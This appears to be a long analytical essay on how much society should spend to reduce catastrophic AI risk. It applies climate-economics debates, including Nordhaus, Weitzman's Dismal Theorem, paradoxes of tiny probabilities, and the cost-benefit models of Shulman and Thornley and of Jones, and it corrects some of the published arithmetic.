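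If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, against 2% for the old one, full adoption should take about 40 years. Under the formula, no sector adopts it for roughly the first 18 years, and fewer than a third have adopted it by year 30. If the technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology would also do more damage in a disaster, and because so much of its benefit lies far in the future, a short delay loses little by comparison.

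The value of learning supports delaying protection in the climate argument, but in this model it supports delaying adoption. The cautious course is to put off whichever step is harder to reverse. A hospital that has dismissed its clerks and rebuilt its records around an AI system may be unable to go back, whereas a government can cut a safety-testing programme next year if the danger proves small. Someone who believes in waiting for evidence could therefore want to slow the spread of AI in hospitals and fund safety tests immediately.

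The model leaves out protection, so it cannot be used to decide how much to spend on protection. Acemoglu and Lensman note that if regulation can prevent misuse, faster adoption may be best. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's benefits, a higher growth rate should also speed up adoption, though adoption should still be gradual. They also assume that society learns about the danger at the same rate however widely it uses the technology. If people can discover the problems only through use, a few early trials might be worth more than waiting.

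Unregulated firms would adopt too fast, because they bear only part of the damage. They might also adopt in the wrong order. For instance, AI-written disinformation could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A uniform tax across sectors can slow adoption but cannot change the order. A regulator could change the order by barring the new technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

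### A gradual policy for AI

Nordhaus designed the ramp for carbon, and applying it to AI is an analogy. A foundation that followed it would start with harms it can already measure, such as fraud and unsafe medical advice, because it can check whether its spending reduces them. It would give less to work on alignment failure at first, and more as evidence of danger accumulated. It would also fund resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. Backup systems that keep a hospital running after a cyberattack are useful whether the attacker is a criminal using a chatbot or an AI system that nobody controls.

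The economist Joshua Gans gives some support to this order in a blog post. He argues that malicious people will be able to use AI to cause harm before any superintelligent system could threaten humanity, and that the earlier danger needs more attention. In a working paper, Gans finds that making firms pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance, because regulators know more by then. This approach suits fraud and bad advice, where a victim can sue, but not a harm that bankrupts the company responsible or leaves nobody to bring the case.

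Nordhaus's list of early investments weakens the climate analogy as an argument for delaying alignment work. He wanted to start research into low-carbon technology at once and postpone deep cuts in emissions, which were more expensive. The closest AI equivalent is to fund alignment research now and delay the most costly restrictions until the evidence is stronger.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the most developed recent argument for resilience in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, and they do not start from discounting. They expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set more by people and organisations than by the technology's capabilities. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* argued that AI is "normal" in the way electricity and the internet are, and contrasted this with treating it as a separate, possibly superintelligent species. All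 three expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want many defences, of which alignment is only one. They call resilience the most neglected of these and think it should become central.

Kapoor and colleagues share the gradualist's interest in evidence. They plan regular tests of whether AI agents can carry out open-ended AI research, to get early warning of AI speeding up its own development. In the first round, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues also agree that slowing change can provide useful time. But they do not argue that later harms should count for less or that money would earn more elsewhere, and they want serious institutional reform now. They object to limits on adoption that only protect existing arrangements, such as resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Acemoglu and Lensman would allow longer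 delays wherever a mistake could be both very damaging and hard to undo.

A foundation can also invest its money and give it away later. At 4.5% a year, $10 million becomes about $12.5 million in five years and $24 million in 20. Waiting does more good only if the usefulness of each dollar falls by less than about 4.3% a year. A dollar for alignment research might become more useful if researchers learn which methods work, or useless if the catastrophe comes first. Very fast economic growth would also change the return.

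### If the harm comes before the ramp rises

Tightening climate policy gradually suits a harm that builds up over a century. In DICE, the damage from an extra tonne of CO2 on the optimal path rises from $59 in 2025 to $125 in 2050, or about 3% a year. A budget for alignment work that grew at that rate would be only about a third larger after ten years. If advanced AI arrived within a decade, which is disputed, most of the increase would come too late.

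A gradualist can answer that the AI ramp should follow the evidence rather than a fixed schedule, so that spending jumps when warning signs appear. That requires someone to notice the signs, and laboratory tests may not be enough. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) points out that testing a model before release has limited power to predict risk, because harm also depends on how widely people use the model and what they connect it to. It proposes assessing how vulnerable and resilient a whole country is.

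Governments also have to be able to act once they are convinced. DICE lets the share of emissions avoided rise by no more than 12 percentage points every five years, so going from 5% to 100% takes about 40 years, regardless of new evidence. For AI, the equivalent limit might be how fast a regulator can hire engineers or a legislature can pass a law. *Radical Optionality* concludes that governments should build the capacity to regulate AI now, because earlier technologies took decades to spread after the first breakthroughs, while AI advances in months. This keeps the gradualist's reluctance to impose strict rules on weak evidence, but moves some of the spending earlier. That money may be wasted if the danger never appears, but a regulator that waits for proof may still be hiring engineers when it needs them.

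## The case for insuring against catastrophe whatever the discount rate

A gradual policy suits a danger whose expected damage comes mostly from moderately bad outcomes. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2009) argued that with climate change, a small chance of catastrophe could matter more than the dispute over δ and η. Spending to prevent it would then be more like buying fire insurance than investing for a return.

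Weitzman started from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. On average, they gave roughly a 5% chance that it exceeds 7 °C. He then added the methane and carbon dioxide that warming might release from thawing ground, and guessed at a 5% chance of more than 10 °C of warming in about two centuries and a 1% chance of more than 20 °C. He called these numbers "unbelievably crude", but thought nobody could do much better because the world has no experience of such warming. Scientists have since narrowed the range for climate sensitivity. Dethier, in *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, notes that in 2021 the UN's climate science panel put its "very likely" upper limit at 5 °C, though the panel had less confidence in that figure than in the lower limit.

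### How limited data fatten the tail

Weitzman's result, which he called the Dismal Theorem, depends on fat tails. A probability distribution has a fat tail if the probability of outcomes falls only slowly as they become more extreme. Let C be consumption about two centuries from now, after subtracting all climate damage, with present consumption set at 1. C is uncertain, and so is its logarithm, ln C, which falls by the same amount every time C halves.

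Suppose first that ln C follows the familiar bell curve and that economists know how wide the curve is. The uncertainty then lowers the discount rate somewhat, to

r = δ + ηg − ½η²s²

where g is now average growth and s measures the spread around it. Nothing dramatic happens, because a bell curve has thin tails.

Economists have to estimate the spread from limited data, and the true spread may be wider than their estimate. To allow for this, they average over all the bell curves that could have produced the data, and the few very wide ones fatten the tail of the combined curve. With ten observations, an outcome five standard deviations below the mean has a chance of about 1 in 3,700, compared with 1 in 3.5 million if the spread were known exactly. With a hundred observations, the chance is about 1 in 800,000. More data always help, but no finite amount makes the tail as thin as the bell curve's,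 because disasters are too rare to provide many observations.

The last step compares how fast the probability of a disaster falls with how fast the value of avoiding it rises. When consumption is C, an extra unit is worth C^(−η). With η at 2, a society reduced to a tenth of present consumption values that unit 100 times as much as people do today. At a hundredth of present consumption it is worth 10,000 times as much, and at a ten-thousandth, 100 million times. Each of the last two steps doubles the fall in ln C and squares the value. Far out in the tail of a distribution estimated from ten observations, doubling the fall divides the probability by only about 1,000. The value eventually rises faster than the probability falls, so adding up value times probability over all possible disasters gives an infinite total.

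This happens for any η above zero. A positive δ doesn't prevent it, because it only multiplies an infinite total by a fraction, which leaves it infinite.

### A floor under consumption

Weitzman thought the infinity showed how heavily the calculation depends on the very worst outcomes. He did not believe that a society would give up everything it has for one more dollar in 200 years. To get a finite answer, he set a floor on consumption, D, at which people die, and tied it to a number λ (lambda), which works like the value of a statistical life but for a whole civilisation. A society that accepts a small extra chance p of its own end will want its consumption to rise by a fraction λp in return. For one person λ is about 100, so someone would want 1% more consumption to accept a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Weitzman expected a much larger number for civilisation, and he tried 1,000.

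With η at 2, and with death counted as zero, the wellbeing from consuming C is

U(C) = 1/D − 1/C

At present C is 1, so wellbeing is 1/D − 1, and a small increase in consumption adds wellbeing at a rate of 1. Dividing wellbeing by that rate gives λ = 1/D − 1. If λ is 1,000, then present wellbeing is also 1,000, and D is 1/1,001, or about 0.1% of present consumption.

Now suppose there is a 0.5% chance of ruin. Doing nothing gives expected wellbeing of 0.995 × 1,000, or 995. Paying a share x of consumption to remove the danger gives 1,001 − 1/(1 − x) for certain. The two are equal when 1/(1 − x) is 6, so x is five-sixths, or about 83%. More generally,

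x = pλ ÷ (1 + pλ)

Weitzman left discounting out of this example. Putting it back is a simple extension: if the ruin would come in 200 years, δ reduces the weight of the loss before the comparison with today's sacrifice. The share of present consumption worth paying to remove the 0.5% risk then becomes:

| λ | No discounting | δ = 0.1% (Stern) | δ = 1.5% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33% | 29% | 2% |
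| 1,000 | 83% | 80% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 98% | 98% | 71% |

As with extinction counted in lives, growth discounting hardly affects these figures. But δ matters again once there is a floor, so "whatever the discount rate" is literally true only of the infinite version. Still, a plausible disagreement about λ can change the answer as much as the dispute between Stern and Nordhaus does. If ruin could come in 20 years instead of 200, the payment at Nordhaus's δ and a λ of 1,000 would be 79%.

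### Runaway computer systems

Weitzman listed the possible causes of catastrophe besides climate change that he took seriously: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, nuclear proliferation, strangelets (hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves) and "runaway computer systems". He wrote that each might deserve its own analysis. He thought climate change was more critical than any of them, but admitted that this was perhaps "little more than raw intuition".

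He did give reasons in two cases, and they amount to asking how much people know that makes the worst outcomes unlikely. Some of that knowledge comes from data. Astronomers can track asteroids and know how often large ones have hit the Earth, which puts the chance of such a collision in the next two centuries thousands of times below his 1% chance of extreme warming. The rest is prior knowledge, a general reason to expect that the worst will not happen. Genes escaping from modified crops would have to compete with wild plants, and natural selection has already eliminated countless mutations. For climate he found little of either kind, because the planet may never before have received so much greenhouse gas so quickly.

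Weitzman did not apply this test to computers. Relevant data on AI are scarce, because nobody has observed a system far more capable than people, and experience with weaker systems may not carry over, just as records of 1 °C of warming are little guide to 10 °C. There is also no obvious counterpart to natural selection that would keep a system with the wrong aims harmless. Such a system would need chips, electricity and, for now, human workers, but these limits may weaken as companies connect AI to more of the economy. Dethier suggests that a "Skynet-style AI", named after the computer in the *Terminator* films, may have a much thicker tail than climate change, because it is far more speculative.

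That last reason should make people uneasy. If ignorance alone thickened the tail, any invented disaster would qualify, and the less anyone knew about it, the more money should be spent insuring against it. Weitzman's case for climate also rested on a physical mechanism and on published studies that quantified the tail. AI has no measured quantity like climate sensitivity, and most estimates of its risk are expert judgements. Uncertainty about AI is now comparable to uncertainty about climate, and perhaps greater, since climate scientists have narrowed their range, but there is much less evidence for the tail in AI's case.

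Climate damage can take any size from trivial to total, which is why the unknown spread matters so much in the theorem. Human extinction by AI either happens or doesn't, so the main unknown is p, and the simple formula with pλ fits the problem better than the theorem.

### Nordhaus's reply

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepted that the Dismal Theorem follows from its assumptions but doubted that climate change satisfies them. He illustrated the theorem with a building code. Planners who consider only earthquakes likely to happen at least once a century conclude that houses should stand 100 metres from a fault. As they include rarer and rarer earthquakes, the safe distance normally soon stops changing much. Under the Dismal Theorem, it would go to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, and never settle, so there would be no best policy.

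In Nordhaus's simplified version, consumption itself has the fat tail. In Weitzman's it is the logarithm of consumption, which makes severe losses much more likely. With the milder assumption, a fat tail is no longer enough to make the value of an extra unit infinite. That also requires

η > 1 + a

where a is the tail exponent, a number that is higher when the tail is thinner. People must therefore be very averse to loss, or the tail must be very fat.

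To estimate a, Nordhaus collected falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Falls of more than half made up about 1% of the record, and wars and commodity price shocks caused many of the worst. He estimated a at about 4.2 for all falls above 15%, and at about 2.4, with a wide margin of error, for falls above 70%. Using 3 as a round figure, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

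The arithmetic seems too favourable to his side, though. He measured the exponents from the share of disasters at or above a given size, and with an exponent a measured that way, the total becomes infinite once η reaches a, not a + 1. The threshold for the worst disasters is then about 2.4, not far above the η of 2 that both economists have used. The sample also includes only countries that collapsed while the rest of the world carried on and could trade with them or send aid, so it contains little information about a disaster that leaves nobody outside to help.

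His other objections don't depend on those estimates. If consumption near zero is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of a collision, even 1 in 10^20. Nordhaus found this absurd and preferred to treat ruin as extremely but not infinitely bad. Weitzman's floor does the same, which removes the absurdity, but somebody still has to choose λ. If $10 trillion is a tenth of a year's consumption, spending it makes sense only when the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 9,000 with λ at 1,000, or about 1 in 90,000 with λ at 10,000.

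Nordhaus also pointed out that the theorem does not include policy. If nobody can deflect an asteroid, there is no reason to spend money trying, however terrible a collision would be. A bad tail matters only if something can be done to change it. This may be his most useful point for a foundation considering AI. The 83% in Weitzman's example would buy complete safety. Cutting the same risk by a tenth is worth about 33%, still a huge amount, but a programme that leaves the risk unchanged is worth nothing. The size of a possible disaster can justify paying for alignment research only once someone has shown that the research makes disaster less likely.

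He concluded that no "loaded gun" had turned up to show that extreme outcomes dominate climate policy. He thought they might still dominate in other areas, from earthquakes and financial meltdowns to exotic dangers such as asteroids and "robotic enslavement", and he wanted economists to keep watching for them. Both men listed AI as a possible catastrophe without analysing it.

### Where the argument stands

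Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, had already answered an earlier version of these objections. He agreed that economists can easily get rid of the infinity by adding a floor or cutting off the tail. They are then left with a large finite number that depends on exactly where they put the floor or the cut, and they have no good way to check that choice. His example was damage from high temperatures. Standard models assumed that damage rises with roughly the square of the warming, mainly because economists were used to that formula. It fits small amounts of warming, but so do other formulas that give very different results at 10 °C.

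He also thought the two sides should not have to meet the same standard of proof. Suppose one expert tells a homeowner that fire insurance is unnecessary and another, equally credible, tells her to buy full cover. She should favour buying it, because an uninsured fire would cost her far more than an unneeded policy. Under the earlier formula, someone who gives equal odds to a 0.5% chance of ruin and to no chance at all faces a 0.25% chance, and should pay 71% of consumption to remove it, not half of the 83% that a 0.5% chance would justify.

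Nordhaus had warned that anyone who accepted the theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over all the other possible disasters. Weitzman called this guilt by association, since the existence of other dangers does not make climate change safer. He wrote that fat tails favour stronger action than the standard models recommend, but he didn't show how much stronger or claim that the theorem could determine how much to spend.

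Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sorted the objections into three kinds and rejected two. Some critics had argued that the infinite value applies only to the first sliver of consumption sent safely into the future, because once people have put a little aside, nobody can fall to zero and the next unit has a finite value. Millner replied that nobody can send consumption two centuries ahead with certainty, and that cutting emissions only changes the odds. He then worked out how thin a policy would have to make the tail for the expected loss to be finite. If carbon dioxide settled at twice its pre-industrial level and damage followed the formula in Nordhaus's model, η would have to be below 1.5. With a steeper damage formula from Weitzman, it would have to be below 1.15.

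Other critics had disputed the fat tail. If climate sensitivity is very high, the warming takes a very long time, so there may be a limit to how hot the planet can get by any given date. Millner accepted this, and agreed that different starting assumptions about the unknown spread can produce a thin tail. But he thought consumption could reach zero at some temperature within that limit. The usual models rule this out by assuming that people still consume even when the average temperature is high enough to boil blood.

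He accepted the third objection, which concerns the formula for wellbeing and which Nordhaus's asteroid illustrates. If zero consumption is only finitely bad, the infinity disappears, and for any two policies, outcomes below some small enough probability cannot change which one ranks higher. But this doesn't settle how bad ruin is. In one family of formulas that Millner tried, the value of an extra unit of future consumption varied by a factor of about 100 million, depending on a single number that describes wellbeing when consumption is near zero.

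Millner also pointed out that people would die if consumption fell almost to nothing, yet Weitzman's model in effect tracks the average wellbeing of whoever remains. Millner preferred to multiply the number of people by the amount by which their average wellbeing exceeds some minimum, so a world with no people scores zero rather than minus infinity. Extinction is still bad on this view, but mainly because it prevents the good lives that would otherwise have followed, a claim longtermists also have to defend.

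Dethier sees the dispute between Weitzman and Nordhaus as more about which possibilities to count than about facts. Both agree that nobody can put a precise probability on the collapse of civilisation. Nordhaus treats this uncertainty as a reason to leave collapse out of the model, and Weitzman treats it as a reason to include it. More climate science may change which dangers can be given precise probabilities, but it cannot settle how to treat those that can't. Dethier would compare the policies each approach recommends and use the simpler approach if the policies are much the same.

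### Tiny probabilities and vast losses

Including such dangers in the calculation raises a problem that philosophers have studied without reference to climate. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023), God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each trade looks sensible, but after 50,000 of them the person holds a ticket worth 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and dies that night.

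Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unwelcome features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any certain good for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a large enough prize. A timid theory sometimes refuses to accept a slightly lower chance of winning in exchange for a larger prize, however large that prize is. A theory of the third kind denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. The same problem arises with losses. Russell (*On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, 2021) describes the reckless view, also called fanaticism, as holding that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse.

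Wilkinson (2020), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, is one of the few philosophers to defend fanaticism for its own sake. He considers a donor with $2,000 who can either buy bednets that will certainly save one person from malaria or fund research into a strange form of matter that has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many happy lives in the distant future. His intuition is to save the person, but he distrusts it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss.

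His main argument is that rejecting fanaticism leads to worse conclusions. Beckstead and Thomas, who don't endorse either side, give an example. A raffle has a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. An engineer offers to make the machine save 10,000, except that one time in a hundred it will fail and save only 999. That is plainly an improvement. The engineer then offers 100,000 lives, or 998 after a failure, which is better still. After 1,000 such changes, the machine saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and nobody if it fails. The chance of saving anyone has fallen only from 10% to 9.9%. A timid theory implies rejecting some trade of this kind, even though every step towards it was an improvement.

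Timid theories also make choices depend on things nobody can affect. If there is a limit to how much value good lives can add to the world, the value of helping people today depends on how many good lives there have already been, in distant galaxies or, in Wilkinson's version, in ancient Egypt. *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (Tarsney 2023) likewise concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism are appealing but that nobody can fully satisfy them.

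Ignoring every probability below some threshold fails because the answer then depends on how finely someone divides up the outcomes. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe might consist of 100,000 different scenarios, each with a 1 in 2 million chance. Someone who ignored anything below one in a million would then ignore the whole 5%. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by setting aside only the most extreme outcomes at either end of the range, but the repaired rule is an especially severe form of timidity.

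Fanaticism also has serious drawbacks. A reckless theory values even the smallest chance of an infinite good above any finite good, so speculation about infinities could determine every decision. In Wilkinson's case, the donor will almost certainly let somebody die for nothing.

Society can insure against a 0.5% chance of ruin without settling any of this, because 0.5% is not tiny by these standards. The difficulty is greater for a single donor, whose $10 million might lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Regulators already act on risks to individuals as small as 1 in 100,000, but removing such a risk for ten million people will almost certainly prevent about a hundred deaths, while the donor's gift will almost certainly make no difference. Someone who refuses the devil's last ticket could still make the gift, since one in a million is vastly more than one in 10^21. But no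 natural line separates the two probabilities, so any line a donor draws will probably be hard to defend.

### Several catastrophes and risky remedies

If a 0.5% chance of ruin justifies spending 83% of consumption, society cannot pay that much for each danger on Weitzman's list. Six independent dangers of that size together carry about a 3% chance of ruin. With λ at 1,000, removing all six would be worth 97% of consumption, only a little more than removing one if it were the only danger. The size of the loss also cannot help society choose among them, because each would end in the same ruin. The choice then depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and a well-tested measure against pandemics might remove more than AI research whose effects nobody can measure.

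Dethier therefore objects to models that include poorly understood catastrophes from climate change but omit those from other causes. Such models make climate policy look better than it would if economists counted all these catastrophes, or none. Removing a 1% chance of climate catastrophe over 200 years is extremely valuable if nothing else threatens civilisation in that time, but probably worth much less if something else is very likely to destroy it anyway. The value of reducing AI risk depends on other threats in the same way.

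Remedies can have fat tails as well. Weitzman mentioned reflecting sunlight back into space, which might cool the planet quickly if warming got out of hand but has "its own fat-tailed problems". He raised the same worry about nuclear power and about storing carbon in the ocean floor. Measures against AI could have such problems too. An international body that controlled all the most powerful computers might prevent an alignment failure, but it could also let a future dictatorship stay in power permanently. A long halt to AI development might delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic. Anyone who supports such measures because of a small chance of catastrophe also has to consider the small chance that the measures themselves cause one.

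## The case that rests on people alive today

A simpler argument for reducing AI risk uses only people alive now and the US value of a statistical life, about $10 million. It does not count people not yet born, as longtermists do, or require a price for the survival of a whole civilisation, as Weitzman's argument did. If AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, avoiding that chance is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the roughly $85,000 the country produces per person in a year. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, starts from this calculation in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He reasons that if the danger might arrive at some point in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be appropriate, before allowing for how much of the risk the money can remove.

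The approach is older than the current worry about AI. In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner used the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid disasters that could end humanity. He also noted that giving full weight to future generations could justify extreme sacrifices now. People who share his method later made this their main complaint.

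### A $400 billion package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a list of actual policies. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates for the next hundred years, taken mainly from Toby Ord, are 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade if it stays constant. On these estimates, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

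Their package includes vaccines and protective equipment, arms control, and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans follows in a few steps:

- A cut of 0.1 points in the risk of catastrophe lowers each person's risk of death by about 0.055 points, since at least 5 billion of at most 9 billion people would die.
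- Across 330 million Americans, that prevents 181,500 expected deaths.
- At $7 million each, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- If the benefit arrives only after ten years, a discount rate of 7% reduces it to $646 billion.

About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive. Counting only them, the benefits are $517 billion, and the package still passes a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the package's effect. With that estimate, a more usual value of life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

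Because the delay is only ten years, the discount rate matters little here. Under their most cautious assumptions, the package would fail only at a rate above about 12%, well above any rate in the climate dispute. The result is much more sensitive to the assumption about effectiveness. If the package lowered the risk by 0.05 points instead of 0.1, it would fail at a discount rate of 7%.

AI safety and governance also account for at most $10 billion of the roughly $320 billion in itemised costs. Nearly all the rest pays for defences against pandemics, including a $122 billion network that would search wastewater and waterways for new pathogens. Shulman and Thornley point out that the pandemic measures would be worthwhile just for preventing outbreaks as bad as Covid, which happen about once a century. AI safety spending can't be justified in the same way, because there is no comparable record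 of past AI disasters. Taken alone, the $10 billion would pass their test if it lowered the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000, but nobody could tell afterwards whether it had achieved even this small reduction.

### Longtermism's limited role

Shulman and Thornley are sympathetic to longtermism, but they think its best-known argument would require too much sacrifice from people alive today. If the absence of future generations would be an overwhelming loss, a government should accept severe hardship now for a minute reduction in the risk of extinction. It might cut pensions and medical care to pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly dangerous technologies, or to build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation, and voters would remove it from office.

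They therefore want longtermists to ask governments only for what ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports, and to do so sincerely rather than as a first step towards asking for more. This also rules out counting trillions of future lives when working out a policy's cost per life saved, then calling the policy cheap by the standard that regulators use for people alive today.

Their claim that this would give up little safety depends on diminishing returns. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak then becomes an existential catastrophe (extinction or some equally permanent ruin). Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and early detection could halve the second. The total risk is 1%, so either measure alone removes half a percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter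 of a point. If governments buy the best measures first, the ones that only a longtermist would fund reduce the risk by less and less.

This is plausible for pathogens, where defences work in layers, but it may not hold for AI. If a cheap research programme would leave most of the risk in place and only a long, costly halt would remove it, the halt might be the measure that matters.

Longtermism still has a role in persuading the public. Refuges for rebuilding civilisation would save few people alive today, so self-interest alone wouldn't justify funding them. But many voters care about more than themselves, and a government can count what they would be willing to pay for refuges. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

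### Jones's model

Shulman and Thornley test one package at one price, while Jones asks how much a society should spend in total. Jones earlier studied how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth, but here he assumes that somebody will develop AI regardless.

His model has a single typical person who cares only about their own life and divides income between consumption and safety for ten years. At the end of that time, humanity either goes extinct or carries on. Let x be the share of income that goes to safety, p(x) the probability of extinction at that level of spending, V the value of the rest of the person's life, and β the weight that a benefit ten years away gets today. (Jones writes δ for the probability.) With income set at 1, the person chooses x to maximise

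u(1 − x) + (1 − p(x)) × βV

where u is the wellbeing from consumption. More safety means less to enjoy now and a better chance of being alive later. The best x is the point at which the two balance:

u′(1 − x) = −p′(x) × βV

The left side is the wellbeing lost by giving up a little more consumption. The right side is the resulting increase in the chance of survival, multiplied by the value of survival.

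To get numbers out of this, Jones has to say how spending affects the risk. He assumes that

p(x) = p₀ × (1 − φ + φe^(−αx))

Here p₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the largest share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline, p₀ is 1% over ten years and φ is a half. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, which makes α about 6.9.

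The $10 million value of life is about 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. That figure applies to a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, and after ten years only 30 remain, so Jones reduces it to $7.5 million, or about 135 years of consumption. Each year of delay reduces the weight of a benefit by 1%, which puts β at about 0.90. With η at 2, the condition becomes

e^(αx) = α × φp₀ × β × 135 × (1 − x)²

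If x is zero, the left side is 1 and the right side about 4.2, so spending is worthwhile. As x rises, the left side grows and the right side shrinks until they meet at about 3, where x is 15.8%. On this calculation, society should spend 15.8% of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

Jones finds that the best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk is 8.3% if the risk is half as large, and also 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million. The share is 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation the size of the present one, with each of its members valued at twice an average living American because they would have their whole lives ahead of them.

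Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from zero to 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them, and the runs with zero were mostly those where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These figures come from the March 2025 version. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), likewise concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases Jones considered, with no weight on future generations.

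Jones did not vary the discount rate in those results, but his equation makes it easy to do so. His baseline is equivalent to a δ of about 1%. Raising δ to about 5%, more than three times Nordhaus's figure, lowers the best share from 15.8% to about 11%, and δ would have to reach about 17% to bring the share to zero. By contrast, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.1% is enough to bring it to zero. δ has a small effect partly because the calculation discounts only the ten-year delay and holds the value of life fixed at $10 million. That value presumably already reflects people's impatience, which influences what they will pay for safety.

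### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

Jones's percentages look too high, and they can be checked without the equation. Spending 15.8% of income a year for ten years adds up to more than a year and a half of income. At Jones's figure of $56,000 in consumption per person, the programme would cost each American about $88,000. It would reduce risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $25,000 if a life is valued at $7.5 million.

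The mismatch seems to arise because Jones counts ten years of spending when he works out how much risk it removes, but only one year's lost consumption as the cost. Counting all ten years of lost consumption divides the right side of his equation by ten, with the results shown in the table. Jones reports the middle-column figures for the baseline, the 2% risk and the future generation. The other figures come from solving his equation again.

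| Assumption changed | Best share of GDP, Jones's equation | Best share with all ten years of cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (risk of 1%) | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Risk of 5% | about 33% | about 8% |
| Risk of 10% | about 40% | about 16% |
| δ of about 5% instead of 1% | about 11% | 0 |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | about 5% |

With the full cost included and Jones's other baseline assumptions unchanged, spending is worthwhile only if the risk over the decade is above about 2.4%. His simulations use the same equation, so their averages must also be too high.

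This weakens the claim that a 1% risk is enough to justify large measures. Stanford GSB (2026) reports Jones saying that people need not expect a 90% chance of disaster to want to act, and that even 1% justifies economically large measures. On the corrected figures, 1% justifies them only if safety spending works better than his baseline assumes, or if future people count for something. Ord's estimate of 10% over a century, spread evenly, is only about 1% per decade. But someone who expects a 5% or 10% chance within ten years can still reach Jones's conclusion from self-interest alone. Discounting still matters less, because raising δ to 5% moves the threshold only from 2.4% to about 3.6%.

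The zeros also depend on a pessimistic assumption about how much risk spending can remove. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year of US output, about $30 trillion, would remove just a quarter of a percentage point of risk. Shulman and Thornley expect their first $400 billion to remove 0.1 points of risk from all causes, about 20 times as much as the same sum removes in Jones's baseline. If early spending on AI safety is anywhere near that effective, some of it is easily worthwhile at a 1% risk, though useful projects might run out long before spending reached 1% of GDP.

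### Airbags

Justin Wolfers, an economist who writes for a general audience, took up Jones's argument in a September 2026 essay, *How Much Would You Pay to Prevent the AI Apocalypse?*, and again in *Behind Every Number is a Person* (2026), which compares AI safety with airbags. Americans spend roughly $6 billion a year on airbags, which save about 5,000 lives. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $50 billion, and nobody calls airbags "a war on driving". Wolfers then cites Jones's view that spending 1% of GDP on AI safety, more than $300 billion a year, would be conservative.

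The comparison provides a test of whether the spending is worthwhile. At $10 million a life, spending $300 billion a year has to prevent 30,000 expected American deaths annually. Among 340 million people, that means lowering the chance of extinction by about 0.009 percentage points every year, or about 0.09 points over a decade. If the risk for the decade is 1%, the spending would have to remove nearly a tenth of it. That isn't an outlandish hope, but no one can check it by counting survivors, as engineers do when they compare crashes with and without airbags.

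In *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?* (2026), Wolfers answers a reader's worry that safety rules could wipe out America's investment in AI. He thinks Americans should be more comfortable with losing that money. It amounts to a year or two of economic growth, he says, while the possible gains and losses from very powerful AI run to quadrillions or quintillions of dollars, so a loss of trillions has "too few zeros" to matter.

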